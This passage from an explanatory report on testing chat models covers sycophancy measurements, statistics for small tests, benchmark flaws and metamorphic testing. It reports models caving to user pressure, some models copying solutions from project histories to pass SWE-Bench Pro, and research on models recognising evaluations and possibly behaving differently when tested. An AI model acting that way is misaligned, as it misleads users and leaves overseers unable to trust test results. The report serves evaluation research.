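| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3 → 7.4 | 5.5 → 10.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2 → 7.3 | 1.8 → 12.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 53.8 → 7.2 | 0.9 → 25.5 |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1 → 16.2 | 5.5 → 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7 → 22.3 | 4.5 → 9.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4 → 7.4 | 5.5 → 41.8 |

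The factual prompt sharply reduced sycophancy in all eight models. Coldness rose in all of them, though in three the increase was small enough to be chance. A 60-word accuracy prompt had a similar effect on the four models tested with it. It lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failure rate from 75% to 24% on a smaller set of scenarios, and raised its coldness failure rate from 6% to 40%.

A third prompt kept the instructions about evidence and added guidance on warmth. With it, GPT-6 Astra failed 8.2% of the sycophancy scenarios and none of the coldness ones. The researchers had tuned that prompt against their own grading rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

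The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed, so these failure rates do not estimate everyday behaviour. Results from single conversations were also unstable. When three models repeated 100 of the sycophancy scenarios three times, only 49% to 62% of the scenarios got the same verdict every time. The comparison between prompts is much more reliable, because the prompts' effects are far larger than the changes from one full run to the next.

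Of the sycophancy failures that the grader quoted, 94% came after the first reply, so a test that stopped there would have missed most of them. The most common failure was giving up a supported position under pressure, which occurred in 33% of the sycophancy scenarios with the ordinary prompt and 5% with the factual one. Scenarios about family and friends produced nearly twice as many failures as those about science and technology, perhaps because technical claims are easier to check.

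None of the models failed the rule that they should change their position when the user supplies good evidence, even with the factual prompt. But the test may have been easy. In a separate check with GPT-5.6-Luna on 55 of these scenarios, 21 passed without any change of position, mostly because the first answer was already right.

Anyone who adds a similar instruction to their own settings should therefore test all four cells, including those where the model starts out wrong. An instruction to stand firm could lower the correction rate along with the cave rate, or have no effect. When Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, its cave rate with short replies fell only from 7.9% to 7.3%, and its correction rate rose from 13.4% to 14.2%.

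## How many questions and repeats are enough

Lee's instruction lowered the cave rate by only 0.6 percentage points, which is too little to conclude much from. In a test of 20 questions run by hand, even much larger differences may be due to chance. A model can easily get 17 right on one set of 20 and 13 on another set of the same difficulty.

### What a count can support

Suppose a model abandons a right answer in 20% of chats. A tester who runs five chats has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of missing the problem. With twenty chats, that chance falls to 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

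The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from a run without failures. A model that fails 14% of the time would still pass 20 trials in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). Twenty passes in a row therefore rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. For n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n once n reaches about 20.

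| Trials, all passed | Chance of this if the model fails 20% of the time | Chance of this if it fails 2% of the time | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 90% | 45% |
| 10 | 11% | 82% | 26% |
| 20 | 1% | 67% | 14% |
| 50 | Below 0.01% | 36% | 6% |
| 100 | Below 0.01% | 13% | 3% |

When a model passes some trials and fails others, the usual summary is a *confidence interval*, a range of true rates that fit the result. If many testers each drew their own questions and calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. One good method is the Wilson interval. For a pass rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96, it is

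(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 17 passes in 20, this gives 0.79 ± 0.15, or about 64% to 95%. A model with that score could be wrong anywhere from one time in twenty to about one time in three.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the first full account of these methods for language models, recommends a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which works well with thousands of questions. For 17 correct answers out of 20, it gives an interval of 69% to 101%, although accuracy can't exceed 100%. For 20 out of 20, it gives exactly 100%, with no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked the formula on simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests.

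These intervals cover only random error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), Messing points out that averaging reduces the noise from the choice of questions, the wording and the repeats, but not the effect of the model version, the temperature or the scoring method, which stay the same throughout a test. For example, if the grader rejects correct answers, adding more questions will not correct the score.

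### Ten questions asked ten times

A tester who asks ten questions ten times each gets 100 replies, but she learns much less about the subject than she would from replies to 100 different questions. If the model has answered a question correctly once, it will probably do so again.

The *within-question correlation*, ρ, measures how similar the replies to the same question are. It is 0 if every question is equally hard for the model, and 1 if, for each question, the model is either always right or always wrong. A model that is right 85% of the time on half the questions and 15% of the time on the other half has a ρ of about 0.5.

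With R repeats per question, the variance of the score is 1 + (R − 1)ρ times what it would be for the same number of independent replies, where ρ is the correlation between replies to the same question. For ten repeats and a ρ of 0.5, that is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. Ten questions with ten repeats each therefore give 100 replies but only the precision of 100 ÷ 5.5, or about 18, independent ones.

| Repeats of each of ten questions | Replies | Worth, in independent replies |
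|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 13 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 |
| 5 | 50 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 18 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 20 |

On real tests the correlation between repeats can be higher. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, five times each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, and the median correlation was 0.74. Treating each model's 495 replies as independent made the intervals for performance on new problems about half as wide as they should have been. For the median model, unlimited repeats would have made the correct interval only 14% narrower than a single run would. The temperature was 0.3, and a higher setting would probably make repeats more useful.

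Different questions can also be too alike. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many similar problems from each template. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points. When they came from only ten templates, it rose to 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score about half the time. Programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike, with a correlation of about 0.03.

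*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all the rewordings of a question as a single unit when it calculates uncertainty. A tester can do the same by averaging the results for each question and using the number of questions as the sample size.

### When to add questions and when to add repeats

Whether to add questions or repeats depends first on what the tester wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary of work by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A pharmacist who cares about exactly ten drugs can get a more precise result by repeating her ten questions. If those drugs stand for hundreds of others, she needs to ask about more drugs.

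Repeats also show whether a model's failures are predictable. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends running each task several times to see whether an AI agent always fails the same tasks or fails different ones on each run. The Princeton researchers use five runs per task in their own tests.

The value of repeats also depends on the subject. In the NIST work, a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments were valid. Results on the tables varied more between questions, while results on the arguments varied more between replies to the same question, so repeats would add more information on the arguments.

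Zhou and colleagues also derive the best number of repeats when new questions are expensive. In terms of ρ, it is

R = √((1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a new question ÷ cost of a reply)

Suppose it takes nine minutes to write and check a question and one minute to run and grade a reply. With a ρ of 0.5, the best number of repeats is √9, or three. Two or five would be nearly as good, but one or ten would make the variance at least 25% higher for the same total time. If the questions already exist, it is best to ask as many as possible once each.

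Most testers don't know ρ in advance. Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating it in a pilot with two or three repeats, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) similarly recommends at least three wordings of each question and then as many questions as the budget allows. It advises against repeating each wording. That advice is sensible for estimating overall accuracy, but a tester who wants to separate the effect of wording from chance still needs those repeats.

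### Why fixed decoding can hide a failure

Setting the temperature to zero, also called *greedy decoding*, changes what the test measures, so it can't replace repeats. Suppose a model's reply to pushback depends on its first word, which has an 80% chance of being "Yes" (keeping the answer) and a 20% chance of being "Sorry" (abandoning it). At temperature zero the software always picks "Yes", so the measured cave rate is 0%, although the model would cave for one user in five at a temperature of 1. Gupta and colleagues sampled 20 replies per question in their pushback study for this reason.

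Greedy decoding, which sets the temperature to zero, can also hide mistakes in an ordinary accuracy test. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly across questions from one third to one, so its average accuracy is 67%. At a temperature of zero, the model correctly answers only the questions where that chance is above one half, and its score rises to 75%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise and recommends averaging over several replies instead.

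### Hunting for failures

People who test by hand often try one prompt after another until something goes wrong, then share the failure. This works well for finding faults but poorly for estimating how common they are. If a model answers each prompt correctly 98% of the time, a tester who tries 50 prompts has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of finding at least one failure. Testers should therefore report how many prompts they tried, how they chose them and whether they stopped at the first failure.

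In official guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of a similar problem when testers adjust their prompts and settings. It tells them to keep the questions they experiment with separate from those behind the final result, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It also asks them to record the settings they tried and discarded.

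To confirm a failure, the tester should first ask the same question again in 20 new chats. The original failure doesn't count towards the new total, because it is the reason she picked the question. If the true failure rate is 2%, she will see two or more failures 6% of the time. If it is 20%, she will see that many 93% of the time. Two failures in 20 is therefore a reasonable threshold for calling the problem repeatable, as long as she sets it in advance.

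Next she should write new questions that share the feature she thinks caused the failure (*sibling questions*), along with controls that lack it. In the invented example below, a model has wrongly identified 1900 as a leap year in the Gregorian calendar.

| Step | Trials | Failures | Failure rate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: 50 prompts about dates, once each | 50 | 1 | Not an estimate for the question about 1900 |
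| Fresh repeats of the question about 1900 | 20 | 6 | 30% (15% to 52%) |
| Siblings: ten other years ending in 00 that 400 does not divide | 10 | 4 | 40% (17% to 69%) |
| Controls: ten leap years that do not end in 00 | 10 | 0 | 0% (0% to 28%) |

The repeats show that the first failure was not a rare accident. If the four later failures had fallen at random among the 20 siblings and controls, all four would have been siblings only about 4% of the time. That is fairly good evidence that the model has trouble with the exception for years ending in 00. But the siblings all come from one template, so we can infer little from them about other questions on dates.

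If none of the 20 repeats had failed, the tester should have reported that too. The original failure would still be real, but the failure rate for that question would probably be below 14%.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

A tester choosing between two models should give both the same questions, with the same wording, settings and grader. She can then look at the questions where the models differ. For example, model A might get 80 out of 100 questions right and model B 72.

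| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 70 | 10 |
| A wrong | 2 | 18 |

If she had only the two totals, the 95% interval for A's lead of 8 points would run from about −4 to 20, so B might well be the better model. The paired calculation scores each question as 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The 95% interval for the average of these scores runs from about 1 to 15 points. It is narrower because most questions are easy for both models or hard for both, and that shared difficulty cancels out.

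A simpler check uses only the 12 questions on which the models differ. If the models were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, would happen about 4% of the time. With five or fewer such questions, the result would not reach the usual 5% threshold even if one model did better on all of them, since five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time. A 20-question test run by hand will often have too few disagreements to show which model is better.

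Miller uses two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how misleading raw scores can be. Dreadnought scores about 3 points higher on two of three benchmarks, and Galleon scores 2.5 points higher on the third. But only Galleon's lead is larger than chance would easily explain, largely because the third benchmark has far more questions.

Repeats are more useful in a paired comparison than in a test of one model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that chance variation in the answers usually mattered more than the choice of questions. This doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues, because pairing removes much of the variation in difficulty that repeats cannot reduce. For two models that each get about half of the 164 problems in HumanEval right, Wang estimates how large a gap has to be to pass the 5% threshold:

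- 11 points with one answer per problem and no pairing
- 8 points with pairing
- 2 to 4 points with pairing and an average over many answers

With several answers per question, the tester should average each model's results on a question before subtracting one from the other.

Planning to detect a particular gap takes even more questions, because a test that only just reaches the threshold will often miss a real difference. Under one set of Miller's assumptions, a paired test with 198 questions and one answer per question has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 13.2 points. With ten answers per question, the detectable gap falls to 7.5 points. By the same formula, a test with 20 questions would reliably detect only a gap of about 42 points with one answer per question, or 24 points with ten. Detecting a 3-point gap would take 969 questions, even if averaging repeated answers removed all the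 chance variation in them.

Many published rankings depend on gaps smaller than their tests can detect. On the 99 programming problems, Zhou and colleagues compared 15 pairs of models ranked next to each other and could not separate 12 of them at the 95% level, including the pairs within the top three.

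## What a pass or a failure shows

Twenty new chats can show that a failure is real, but not what caused it. The model may not have learned a fact, or it may have learned the fact but failed to use it. The question or the grader may also be at fault, and the tester should check these first because they are the easiest to check.

### Four explanations to rule out first

When Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up their 15 benchmarks, they found that flawed questions and wrong answer keys accounted for more than half of the models' failures on most of them. One question mentioned 14 bags of cookies and asked how many bags there were, but the answer key had 2. The researchers found such cases by giving each question to several models and reading every question that at least one of them missed. The key may be wrong if the models all agree on a different answer, and the question may be unclear if they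 disagree with one another. A tester can do the same with two or three assistants, although this won't catch a faulty question if every model matches the key.

The tester should check the grading next. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems and grades each solution by running tests on the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so it rejected correct solutions that used another name. The audit covered only problems that o3 struggled with, but it still shows that at least 16% of the full set is flawed.

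If the question and the grading are sound, the tester can repeat the question in new conversations to see whether the failure was rare. The last step is to check whether the settings or hidden instructions caused it. The tester can ask the same question through the API without a system prompt, or in the app with memory and standing instructions off, and then try a different reasoning setting.

Sometimes a wrong answer doesn't come from the model at all. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo's follow-up to the first car wash study, describes such a case in an interview-coaching product called InterviewMate. A bug in the product's text matching treated "should i walk or drive" as nearly the same as "tell me about yourself" because both have 22 characters, so the product returned a stored answer.

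### Three follow-up tests

The four main remaining causes are that the model deferred to the user, recalled the answer to a similar question, failed to retrieve the relevant information, or never learned it. To tell these apart, the tester can run the tests below in order, repeating each several times in new chats, until one reliably produces the right answer.

| Follow-up test | Likely cause if the answer is now right |
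|---|---|
| Ask again without revealing what the user thinks | Yielding to the user |
| Keep the logic but change the setting, as with the rucksack and its cover | A recalled answer to a similar question |
| Keep the question, and add a cue that does not contain the answer | Knowledge not retrieved under the first wording |
| None of these helps | Missing knowledge, or a cue the tester has not found |

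The wrong answer is also a clue to why the model failed. If the model gave in to the user's opinion, its answer should change when the user states a different one. If it recalled an old solution, its answer should be correct for the familiar version of the question.

The third test needs the most care. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues used several versions of it in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), on 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave the model the article's text up to just before the answer and had it finish the sentence or answer a question.

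The researchers then removed the article and asked about the fact in both directions. For example, they asked where Oasis first played and which band first played at the Boardwalk. Each direction had two phrasings, and the model answered every question eight times. A fact counted as recalled only if the model was right more than half the time on each of the four questions.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them with reasoning off and 11% or 12% with reasoning on. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these models had stored but not recalled, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. When a strong model gets a fact from Wikipedia wrong, it is therefore more likely to have failed to recall the fact than never to have stored it.

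These figures depend on strict definitions. A model that can name the club where Oasis first played, but can't name the band when given the club, counts as failing to recall the fact. The article's text may also help a model guess, although the researchers chose answers that were hard to guess and turned reasoning off for this part.

Changing the phrasing had no significant effect in any of 104 comparisons. The comparisons looked at the overall distribution of scores, where changes on individual facts can cancel out, which may explain the apparent conflict with the results of Faghih and colleagues. A tester trying to recover a missing fact is still more likely to succeed with reasoning or more context than with another rewording.

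Reversing the question and offering a choice of answers are also useful. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models. But a model guessing among four options would get at least three of eight questions right about a third of the time, so a few right answers are weak evidence that it recognises the fact. It would get six or more right by guessing less than 1% of the time.

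### One success and one failure

A model may fail because of a badly written prompt, too few examples or poor settings, so a failure with one prompt doesn't show that it would fail with every prompt. Gwern Branwen, a writer who experimented with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, made this point in a heading: "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". Branwen compares this to an IQ test, which people can easily fail on purpose but are unlikely to do very well on by accident. On one language benchmark, better prompts raised GPT-3's score from below chance to above 70%.

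This argument is sound for claims about what a model can do, as long as the success is real. One correct "drive" proves little, because a coin toss would produce it half the time. A long correct calculation is much better evidence. The tester also has to check that her prompt didn't supply the answer. DevelopSense's *Experience Report* (2025), by a software tester, asks how much of an assistant's success after repeated nudging comes from the user.

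For claims about reliability, the reverse is true. One confirmed failure refutes the claim that a model always answers correctly, but no number of passes can prove it. Vendrow and colleagues describe the two kinds of claim as two frontiers, the hardest tasks a model can do at all and the hardest it can do consistently without error. Any-wording and every-wording accuracy make a similar distinction for a single set of questions.

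A model can solve hard problems and still fail easy ones. Judging by its contest rating, OpenAI's o3-mini could solve about half of the programming problems in the study by Sinha and colleagues. But it failed a question from Vendrow and colleagues in which someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. The question asked whether "it" was the pen or the coffee. On most of the cleaned-up benchmarks, none of the models Vendrow and colleagues tested in January 2025 got every question right.

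A pass needs checking too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, engineers judged that weak tests could let incomplete work through on 9.4% of the tasks. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Passing by copying shows that a model can find an existing solution, but not that it can write one.

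### A result belongs to a configuration

Jo's first study and the follow-up show how much the instructions around a question can affect the answer. Every row below uses the same question about a car wash 100 metres away.

| Model | Instructions | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same, with details that include where the car is parked | 6 of 20 |
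| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Expert adviser; state the situation, task, action and result | 17 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The same instructions as in the row above | 20 of 20, then 100 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The four steps inside InterviewMate's prompt, first user profile | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The four steps inside InterviewMate's prompt, second user profile | 6 of 20 |

Sonnet 4.5 could evidently answer the question, although it failed every time without instructions. Jo attributes its successes with instructions to the step in which the model states the task. In all 17 successes, the stated task was about getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures it was about getting the person there. This fits Jo's explanation, but Jo did not test that step without the other three steps.

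InterviewMate's prompt had more than 60 lines, including "Lead with specifics". Jo argues that such lines made Sonnet 4.6 commit to an answer before working through the steps. In a separate trial, one reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", then noted that the car had to be at the car wash and ended by recommending driving. The argument is plausible, but Jo did not remove those lines and rerun the test, so something else in the long prompt may have caused the failures. The prompt also cast the model as a candidate in a job interview, where a question about a car wash is out of place.

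The six successes with that prompt are weaker than they look, because an automatic check found only two that mentioned the need to bring the car.

Jo also challenged the wrong answers in the first study by asking, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" The model corrected 53 of the 54 wrong answers it had given without the four steps, but only two of the four it had given with them. Huang and Zhang similarly found that a faulty calculation in an earlier reply made a model less likely to correct itself. Four replies are too few to confirm that pattern in Jo's study, and Jo's question nearly gives away the answer.

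Both studies are small and use one question and one family of models. Jo also set the temperature on Sonnet 4.6, which turned off its extended reasoning. The results are good evidence that a claim such as "Sonnet 4.6 passes the car wash test" is incomplete unless it also gives the instructions and settings. They don't show that the four steps help with other questions, or that long prompts usually do harm.

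### Why published questions lose their value

Once a question and its answer are online, they can enter the training data of later models. OpenAI found that every model it checked, including models from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the official solution or exact problem details for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting the problem never named, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced it.

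OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the test in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation after the later audit, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the best model must have passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the test.

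Developers can also fix a model's answers to famous questions one at a time. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes instructions from Claude's system prompt that told Claude to number each letter before giving a count. When a user presented a classic puzzle, Claude was to quote every premise first, to check that the puzzle wasn't a new variant. Drew Breunig (2025) interprets these instructions as quick fixes for well-known trick questions, such as how many r's there are in "raspberry", and describes a cycle in which Anthropic corrects an observed fault first by changing the system prompt and then through the training of the next model.

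When a fix exists only in the system prompt, an assistant may pass a question in the app and fail it through the API. Some fixes are also broader than others. The instruction about classic puzzles could help with any altered puzzle, while an instruction that gave the answer for "raspberry" would help with only one word. A tester can use sibling questions to find out how broad a fix is.

Web search gives chatbots another way to reach a correct answer. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked chatbots about false stories before and after it published corrections. One Gemini model and Grok used the fact-checks to answer correctly that some images of Earth were AI-generated, while two other Gemini models still got it wrong.

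All three routes mostly produce undeserved passes, so failing a famous question remains informative long after passing it no longer is. Published questions are also useful for checking whether an old fault has returned. For other purposes, testers should write their own questions and keep them private.

### Can the model tell that it is a test?

A model that recognises a test might behave differently from how it behaves with ordinary users. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older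 models.

Models can probably spot tests done by hand as well. One cue in the study was whether the person asking seemed to already know what a good answer would look like, as most testers do. But the researchers asked the models directly whether an exchange was a test, so the scores don't show how often a model checks for a test unprompted, or whether this changes its answers.

The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments. In one, Abdelnabi and Salem adjusted how strongly models represented being tested. This changed the models' safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, Knecht and colleagues added or removed remarks about being tested in models' written reasoning and found at most small effects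 on the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment (whether it behaves as intended) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Much of this research concerns safety, so it provides little evidence about ordinary questions. Recognising a test can't help a model recall a fact it never learned. It could matter more when the tester disputes an answer, because a model that suspects a test might hold its position more firmly than it would with a real user. As a precaution, testers can phrase questions the way they normally write, with a real reason for asking.

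### From odd questions to ordinary use

The DevelopSense report recommends starting with a simple, strange question as a "first-hurdle test", on the grounds that an assistant that handles it badly gives no reason to expect better on harder, more sensible ones. Many people instead dismiss a failure on a question like the car wash one because nobody needs to ask it.

Its own example only partly supports this. The author showed ChatGPT a diagram of five points joined by lines and asked, "What number is this?" The assistant answered 8 and gave an explanation that didn't fit the diagram. It did reasonably well when next asked for standard diagrams of sets with three and two elements, but went badly wrong again when the author pointed out that neither matched the original. Someone who had stopped testing after the first wrong answer would have expected the later errors but not the two good answers.

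There is better evidence that a failure predicts other failures of the same kind. Vendrow and colleagues found that several models, when asked which of two events came second, named the first one more than 85% of the time. People do ask about the order of events, so a single mistake of this kind would have been a useful warning.

On the closely matched pairs in *The Model Says Walk*, GPT-5.4 missed about half of the constraints like the one in the car wash question, but none of four other types. A failure on the car wash question would therefore be a good guide to how the model would answer a question about getting new tyres, but a poor guide to how it handles hidden constraints in general.

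Results on factual questions also depend on which subjects the tester chooses. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning off recalled 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited fifth. A tester who asks only about obscure subjects will underestimate how well the model handles popular ones.

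More than a quarter of the people in the survey that Wunderlich reports chose to walk to the car wash, though presumably very few of them have ever arrived at one without a car. Quickly answering a two-option question is different from running the errand, where people would notice the mistake as soon as they reached for the keys. A chat model usually gets no such reminder, so the comparison with people is only a reason for caution about what a failure shows.

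Psychologists deal with this problem by checking whether a test score predicts the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns that a model's answers to a personality questionnaire may not match what it does on related tasks. For odd questions, the most direct evidence would come from comparing many models' scores on them with the models' error rates in everyday use, which neither Wunderlich nor DevelopSense did.

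A user can roughly estimate how often a weakness affects her own questions. Suppose she finds that four of her last 200 questions to an assistant depended on an unstated requirement. If the assistant fails half of such questions, it fails about 1% of hers for this reason (4/200 × 1/2). She can then ask those four again in new chats and grade the replies. If one of the questions was about whether a visitor needs to bring a passport to an appointment, even a 1% error rate may be too high.

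## How hand tests compare with formal evaluation

One person can repeat four questions and read the replies in a few minutes. Repeating four thousand questions and reading every reply after each change to the model would take several people, so developers and researchers use methods that require less reading.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with an answer key or marking scheme, which lets people score many models in the same way. *Metamorphic testing*, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998, needs no answer key. For a chat model, a program alters each question by a fixed rule, asks both versions and checks whether the answers are related as expected. In *automated auditing*, one model converses with the model being tested, and usually another model grades the conversation.

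*Formal verification* proves mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input. A metamorphic test of a shortest-path program compares the distances in both directions for some pairs of points, while a proof would cover every pair in every network. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Nobody can do this for the open-ended answers of a chat model, because the models are far larger and someone would first have to define mathematically what counts as a correct answer to any question. Proof software can still check a single answer to a formal question, as Isabelle did with the Jacobian counterexample, but this doesn't guarantee that the model's next answer will be correct.

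The table compares typical uses of each method.

| | Hand test | Benchmark | Automated relation tests | Audit by another model | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Tens of questions | Hundreds or thousands of questions, usually in one wording | Up to hundreds of thousands of question pairs | Hundreds or thousands of conversations | Every input within the proof's assumptions |
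| Cost | Someone's time on every run | High to build, low to rerun | Low per test, but people must check for false alarms | Model fees and checks on the grader | Expert work, and impossible for open-ended chat |
| Repeatability | Poor without a written record | Good if the version and settings stay fixed | Good if the tester saves the altered questions | Moderate, because the questioning model also varies | Complete |
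| Fit to the user's work | Good if she uses her own tasks | Often poor | As good as the original questions | Depends on the scenarios | Limited to properties that mathematics can express |
| Exposure to training data | Low while the questions stay private | High after publication | Partial, since the originals may be public | Low for newly generated conversations | None |
| What a result supports | A failure exists, or a rough rate for similar questions | Accuracy on these questions with these settings | The model breaks a stated rule on these pairs | A behaviour occurs, at some rate in these scenarios | The property always holds |

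### One rule, many tests

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies of the method. It defines an expected relation as a necessary condition that any correct system must satisfy, so a violation proves a fault. This is strictly true in arithmetic, where a program that squares numbers must give the same result for 7 and −7, and any difference is an error.

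Rules about language are less exact. Zheng and colleagues give the example of replacing "good" with "excellent" in a film review, which should not change its classification as positive. But if the system gives a score instead, stronger praise may deserve a higher one. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* makes this point with "great" and "superb". The same substitution can therefore be a fair test of a system that classifies reviews but not of one that scores them.

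That paper is the main study behind LLMorph, the tool that Terragni's group built. The group searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated usable relations, and collected 191 different relations from them. Most require the answer to stay the same. The tests described at the start used 36 of these relations on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. GPT-4 failed 14% of its tests, Llama 3.1 failed 18% and Hermes 2 failed 21%. All three models are old, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models would do. The overall failure rate averaged 18%, but it ranged from almost zero on some relations to 80% on one.

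The datasets had answer keys, so the group could also check whether the model's answer to the original question was right. These checks can be used to estimate how many wrong answers a relation catches. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures, which are rounded.

| Task | Tests failed, % | Original answer wrong, % | Wrong original answers that the test flagged, % |
|---|---|---|---|
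| Answering questions about a passage | 12 | 24 | 13 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 17 | 29 | 21 |
| Rating how positive a text is | 25 | 18 | 28 |
| Naming the relation between two people or things | 32 | 87 | 34 |

In every task, the test missed most of the wrong answers because the model answered both versions wrongly without breaking the rule. The 87% in the last row is inflated because the answer key listed only one relation where several could be right. Applying several relations to the same question would catch more errors than applying one, but a model that was consistently wrong could pass them all.

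The study also reports that in about 11% of tests, the relation failed although the original answer was right, and presents these as faults that labelled data would miss. This overstates the method's advantage, because when the answer should stay the same, the answer key for the original question also applies to the altered one, and someone with the key could have graded both. Metamorphic testing is most valuable where there is no key, as with most questions people ask a chat model.

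### False alarms

About 62% of the failures in the group's hand-checked sample were real faults. If that share held for all the tests, the true failure rate would be about 11% instead of 18%. This estimate is rough because the sample included three failures from each combination of model, task and relation, regardless of how common failures were in that combination.

Faulty alterations were the most common cause of false alarms. One rule that introduced spelling mistakes changed "capital" in "What is the capital of Chile?" to "apitpul", which a person might well fail to recognise. The group used Hermes 2, itself one of the models under test, to make the more complex alterations and had not formally checked how well it made them.

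Comparing the answers caused other errors. LLMorph uses a small language model to score how similar two answers are in meaning. It sometimes scored "unknown" and a longer way of saying "I don't know" as different, which accounted for 31% of the false alarms in the question-answering task. It could also treat two correct answers as conflicting. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model can reasonably give either relation.

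Even when two answers really disagree, someone still has to work out which one is wrong. In the glacier example from *LLMORPH*, the passage says that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asks what features glaciers form. GPT-4o replied "unknown" to the original and "cirque" after the tool added spaces. Glaciers do form cirques, by eroding rock, but the paper says they do not and counts "unknown" as right. "Unknown" is still defensible, because the prompt restricted the model to the passage. Judging the two answers therefore requires some knowledge of geology and a close reading of the instructions.

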